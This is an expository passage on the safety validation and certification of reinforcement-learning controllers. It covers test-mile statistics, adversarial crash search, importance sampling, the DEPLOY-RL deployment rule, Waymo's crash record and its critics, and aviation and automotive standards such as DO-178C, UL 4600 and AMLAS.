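These are minimums, because a real fleet will have some crashes. To estimate a fatality rate to within 20%, testers need to observe (1.96/0.2)², or about 96, deaths. At the human fatality rate, that takes 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. A safer car would need even more miles, because deaths would be rarer. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers can't establish safety by test-driving alone, at least for deaths and injuries.

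### Where dimension comes in

None of these formulas depends on the number of dimensions. Three thousand random trials without a failure give the same 0.1% upper bound on the failure rate for a pendulum as for an arm that works from camera images. High dimensionality makes testing harder by removing the other things testers could use besides the number of trials.

Testing relies partly on a controller behaving similarly in similar situations, which lets a few thousand well-chosen trials cover a pendulum's whole range. Policies that work from images offer much less assurance of this. For example, tiny changes to the image misled policies trained to play Atari games.

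The bound also assumes that the trials are a random sample of the conditions in use. A tester can sample the pendulum's conditions by drawing two numbers at random, but nobody can draw a random kitchen or street, so testers list features and combine them. If they describe a scene by 12 features with five options each, there are 244 million combinations. Simulating each for one minute would require 464 years of simulated time, which a large computer cluster could run. With 20 features, it would require 181 million years. Even then, the list might omit details that matter, such as the raincoat in an example from Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, where a child in a yellow raincoat and red boots appears among reflected red lights.

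The third loss comes with every update. When engineers correct one module of a conventional program, they can often argue that the others still behave as before. They can't argue this for a retrained network, because policies vary so much between training runs. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Phil Koopman (2025) argues that each update to a vehicle's software may invalidate the experience gathered before it.

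### Looking for failures on purpose

Most random trials test cases in which the controller would not fail anyway. Corso and colleagues' survey covers methods that search for failures directly. Some look for any failure, some look for the most likely one, and others estimate the probability of failure. The opponents in Go and simulated wrestling were trained to find any failure.

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues used reinforcement learning to look for crashes on a simulated three-lane motorway. A network controlled the eight vehicles closest to the car under test and received a reward of 20 points whenever that car crashed. Each vehicle had 33 possible actions every tenth of a second, giving about 1.4 trillion combinations per step. Ordinary PPO failed because crashes were so rare that the few useful examples were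 lost among uneventful ones, a problem the researchers call the "curse of rarity".

The researchers' remedy was to discard every time step in which no crash was close, 99.3% of the total, and join up the rest. The network then learned to cause crashes. In one crash, the car swerved to avoid a vehicle cutting in and hit another beside it. In another, three vehicles boxed the car in.

A search like this is very good at finding problems to fix, but its results are hard to turn into a safety claim. If three drivers act together to make a taxi crash, the scenario may be so unlikely, or the crash so hard to avoid, that it reveals no fault in the taxi. A search that finds no failures may also have been too weak to find them. For example, defended versions of KataGo withstood the old attackers but then lost to new ones.

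### Traffic trained to cause trouble

To estimate a crash rate, testers have to correct for how unusual the staged situations are. Feng and colleagues do this with importance sampling. Let P(x) be the probability of a traffic sequence x in ordinary driving and q(x) its probability in the staged traffic. The estimated crash rate from n tests is

$$\hat P(\text{crash}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{crash}(x_i)\,\frac{P(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

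where crash(x) is 1 if the car crashed and 0 otherwise. For example, suppose a driver cuts in dangerously once in 10,000 opportunities, and the staged traffic does so once in ten. A crash that follows then counts as only a thousandth of a crash. On average the estimate comes out right, provided the staged traffic gives some chance to every sequence that could end in a crash.

The other vehicles mostly behave normally, but at critical moments a trained network sets the probability that one of them makes a hostile move. In the basic simulation, the car crashed in 0.32% of staged tests, compared with 0.000016% in ordinary traffic. Testers need about 30 crashes to estimate the crash rate to within 30% with 90% confidence, and in ordinary traffic that takes 190 million tests. The table shows how many tests each method needed for this precision.

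| Setting | Ordinary traffic | Staged traffic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane motorway, 400 m, simulated | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Three-lane motorway, 25 km, simulated | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| German roundabout, simulated | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Motorway test track, real car | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Urban test track, real car | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

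In the last two rows, a real Lincoln running the open-source driving software Autoware drove on an empty track among virtual vehicles. A few days of work replaced tens of millions of tests, which partly answers Kalra and Paddock's objection.

But the estimated crash rate is accurate only if P(x), the model of ordinary traffic, is accurate. If real drivers cut in twice as often as the model assumes, the estimate will be too low however many tests the engineers run. Feng and colleagues modelled other vehicles and the shape of the road, and left weather for later work. They represented traffic as positions and speeds, which are far simpler than a stream of camera images, and virtual cars can't test whether sensors detect real ones. The estimate was also too low when the researchers trained the traffic in the more usual way, on data from its own current behaviour.

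### A decision rule for trained policies

In *DEPLOY-RL*, Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026) propose a rule for deciding whether a factory should use a policy it has trained. The rule has three possible outcomes: deploy, don't deploy, or abstain and let a conventional controller run the process. They tested it on simulations of a paper mill and of the Tennessee Eastman chemical plant, a standard test problem with 52 measured variables.

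The conditions that might upset a policy come down to a few stress parameters, such as sensor noise, delay and drift. Each simulated run gets a score that falls with safety violations, bad worst cases and slow recovery, and a score below 0.8 counts as a failure. The procedure is as follows:

1. A Gaussian process, the kind of model that kept the pendulum upright, predicts the score across the stress parameters.
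2. The program chooses the next simulation where the predicted score is close to 0.8, where the prediction is uncertain, and where conditions are likely to occur in use.
3. A separate network, the certifier, turns the results into an estimated risk $\hat p$ for the policy.
4. The program checks the certifier on 500 other policies whose failure rates it has measured separately. For each, it records how far the certifier underestimated the danger, and takes the 451st smallest of these errors as a safety margin q.
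5. The factory deploys the policy if $\hat p + q$ is at most 5%, rejects it if $\hat p$ alone exceeds 5%, and otherwise abstains.

If the estimated risk is 2% and the margin is 2%, the total is 4% and the policy goes into use. If the margin is 4%, the total is 6% and the rule abstains.

Of the policies that the rule approved, 4.4% were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best of 14 alternatives. The rule reached a definite answer for 88.6% of policies. The search needed 152 simulations per policy, about half as many as the usual stress-testing methods.

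The guarantee behind these results is much weaker than the results themselves. It says that the probability of a policy being both unsafe and approved is at most 10%, and "unsafe" means failing in more than 5% of scenarios. That probability covers all the policies submitted. If the rule approves half of them, one approved policy in five could be unsafe without breaking the guarantee. If fewer than 10% of submitted policies are unsafe to begin with, a rule that approves everything satisfies it too. (The rule clearly did more than that in the experiments, where 29.4% of ordinary PPO policies turned out unsafe.)

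The mathematics also requires the new policy to be typical of the group used for checking. A manufacturer violates this requirement if it trains 50 policies and submits the best one, or if it changes its training method. Operating conditions must also match the stated ones. The share of unsafe approvals rose from 4.4% to 7.2% with a 10% mismatch and to 19.4% with a 30% mismatch, although continual recalibration reduced the latter figure to 9.2%.

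Jang and colleagues search the stress parameters instead of the plant's many variables, and their method handles about five to ten such parameters. Ten parameters may well be enough to describe what can go wrong in a paper mill, but they are not enough for a kitchen. Jang and colleagues say that the method should not replace certification in aviation or medicine.

### What robotaxis have shown

Driverless taxis provide far more operating experience than any laboratory robot. They combine several kinds of sensor with learned and conventional software, so they are not pure reinforcement learning systems, and human staff can assist remotely. Their crash record is therefore evidence about the whole system, in which learned components play a large part.

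Waymo, the largest American operator, reports driving 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers over the same distance in the same cities. The approximate counts below are calculated from its published percentages and differences.

| Crashes involving | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
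| An airbag in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |

Chance can't explain these gaps. Even in the top row, with three crashes, the long-run average could plausibly be no higher than about nine, still about 85% below the human figure.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), compared federally required crash reports with state police data and found results broadly similar to Waymo's. Smart Cities Dive reports that from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's cars had 1.28 reportable crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Carrier Management (2026) reports 81% fewer crashes with injuries, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. The results varied widely by city, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the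 sample was small. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president calls the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" and says that the federal system for monitoring them needs improvement.

At Kalra and Paddock's human fatality rate, 271 million miles of driving would result in about three deaths, so even a fleet with no deaths would be barely distinguishable from human drivers. That rate covers all American roads, so it is only a rough guide to city streets. Waymo's headline figures combine deaths with serious injuries, which is sensible with so few events, but they don't show whether its fleet has a lower death rate than human drivers.

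Koopman has criticised such comparisons for years. In *Robotaxi Scaling Is Just Beginning*, he finds some of Waymo's statistical assumptions overly aggressive but grants that its studies have improved a bit. By September 2026 the objections included miles driven without passengers, weak human baselines, harm to other road users, the role of remote operators and changing software. Some of these can be checked against the published numbers.

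Empty miles could lower Waymo's injury rate, because an empty car has nobody inside to injure. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. If the same share applied everywhere and, as an extreme assumption, every injury happened on the other half, Waymo's injury rate would be 1.34 per million occupied miles, instead of 0.67 per million total miles. That is still 64% below the human rate of 3.77. Empty seats also can't explain why Waymo's cars injured 93% fewer pedestrians.

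The human baseline matters about as much. Waymo raises the police figures for injury crashes because an estimated 32% go unreported. Without that adjustment, the reduction is 74% instead of 82%. With the extreme assumption about empty cars as well, it is 48%. Koopman is right that the headline number depends on debatable choices, but these two choices don't reverse the result.

Harm to others is harder to measure. A robotaxi that stops or brakes for no reason can cause a crash between two other cars. Waymo's comparison leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its vehicle, because police data also don't count human-driven cars that weren't touched. This keeps the comparison consistent, but it also means the comparison can't measure this kind of harm.

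The objection about changing software and new cities seems the strongest. The 271 million miles cover many software versions. Human drivers have 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, so a new version needs to drive about 14 million miles without a serious crash before its own record shows it is better than a person. Scanlon, whose benchmarks Waymo uses, acknowledges that it takes time after a technology's release before anyone can assess its crashes statistically. During that time, people on the street are part of the test. Waymo calls its crash data retrospective validation and says it uses other methods, set out in a safety case, to judge whether its system is ready.

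### What certification expects of software

Aviation has the most demanding tradition of approving software. Under DO-178C, the usual standard for aircraft software, developers write requirements, derive a design from them, write code to implement the design, and test the code against the requirements. They must record the links between these steps so that an inspector can start from a requirement, such as "stop when a hand comes within 15 centimetres", and find the code that implements it, or start from a line of code and find the requirement it serves. If a line serves no requirement, the developer has to justify it or remove it.

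The inspector cannot trace one of the 92,000 weights in the PR2's network to a single requirement, because the weight contributes a little to hanging up coats, a little to ignoring the background, and perhaps something to a behaviour that nobody has noticed. The inspector also cannot find a particular part of the network that implements the requirement to stop near a hand.

Line and branch coverage, the usual measures of how thoroughly ordinary software has been tested, are also uninformative for neural networks. Testers record which lines and branches their tests have run because an untested branch may hide a fault. But a network runs the same multiplications for every input, so a single image can exercise nearly all the code. Proofs about the network can replace part of this evidence, but so far mainly for small networks whose inputs are measured quantities.

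Size is only part of the reason learned controllers are hard to certify. Even a network with two inputs has weights that can't be traced to requirements, but an engineer can compare a plot of its output with those requirements, which makes up for not being able to read the design.

### Standards and safety cases for learned control

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed a substitute it calls learning assurance. The developer shows that the training data meet stated requirements, that the training process was controlled, and that the model works on data not used in training. EASA's 2024 guidance applies this to supervised and unsupervised learning with models that no longer change after approval. EASA left reinforcement learning to a later edition.

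Reinforcement learning fits such a scheme poorly, even when the finished policy is frozen. In supervised learning, an inspector can examine the data set before training starts. A reinforcement learning agent produces its own data as it learns, so the inspector would have to examine the simulator, the reward and the agent's exploration instead.

Standards for road vehicles leave more to the developer. ISO 21448, from 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as low sun dazzling a working camera. Developers who follow it classify scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known, then try to reduce the hazardous ones, both known and unknown. For a policy that relies on camera images, the unknown hazardous scenarios are the main difficulty. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, adds guidance for artificial intelligence in vehicles. UL 4600, an American standard that Koopman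 helped to write, calls for a safety case for vehicles that drive without human supervision, but doesn't set a required number of test miles. These documents don't depend on one training method, so they can accommodate a policy trained by reinforcement learning, but they don't specify where its developer can find convincing evidence.

The EU's new Machinery Regulation, due to apply from 20 January 2027, requires an outside body to assess safety components whose behaviour is fully or partly "self-evolving" through machine learning. The mug-serving arm's network performs a safety function if it has to keep the gripper away from people. If a conventional filter does that and the network only moves mugs, the manufacturer has a good argument that the rule doesn't apply. The wording also leaves it open to dispute whether the rule covers a network that stops learning before it is sold. The EU's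 AI Act of 2024 leaves most requirements for cars and aircraft to the laws for those sectors.

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, gives the most detailed help with the argument itself. It is used to build the part of a safety case that concerns a learned component. It covers the component's role in the system, its safety requirements, the data, the training, the verification and the deployment, and sets out what the developer should claim at each stage and what evidence should support it. AMLAS was written for supervised learning, but Imrie and colleagues adapted it to reinforcement learning as AMLAS-RL, using the small delivery vehicle described earlier as their example.

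The process is iterative, so when a policy fails a requirement, the team changes the training or the tests and tries again. This is good engineering, but each retry is another chance to approve a bad policy. Suppose a test passes a bad policy 5% of the time. If a manufacturer retrains and retests until a policy passes, and its first 14 policies are all bad, it has about an even chance of approving one of them. A safety case should therefore report the failed attempts along with the successful one, and a policy that passed on the fourteenth try should undergo more trials than one that passed on the first.
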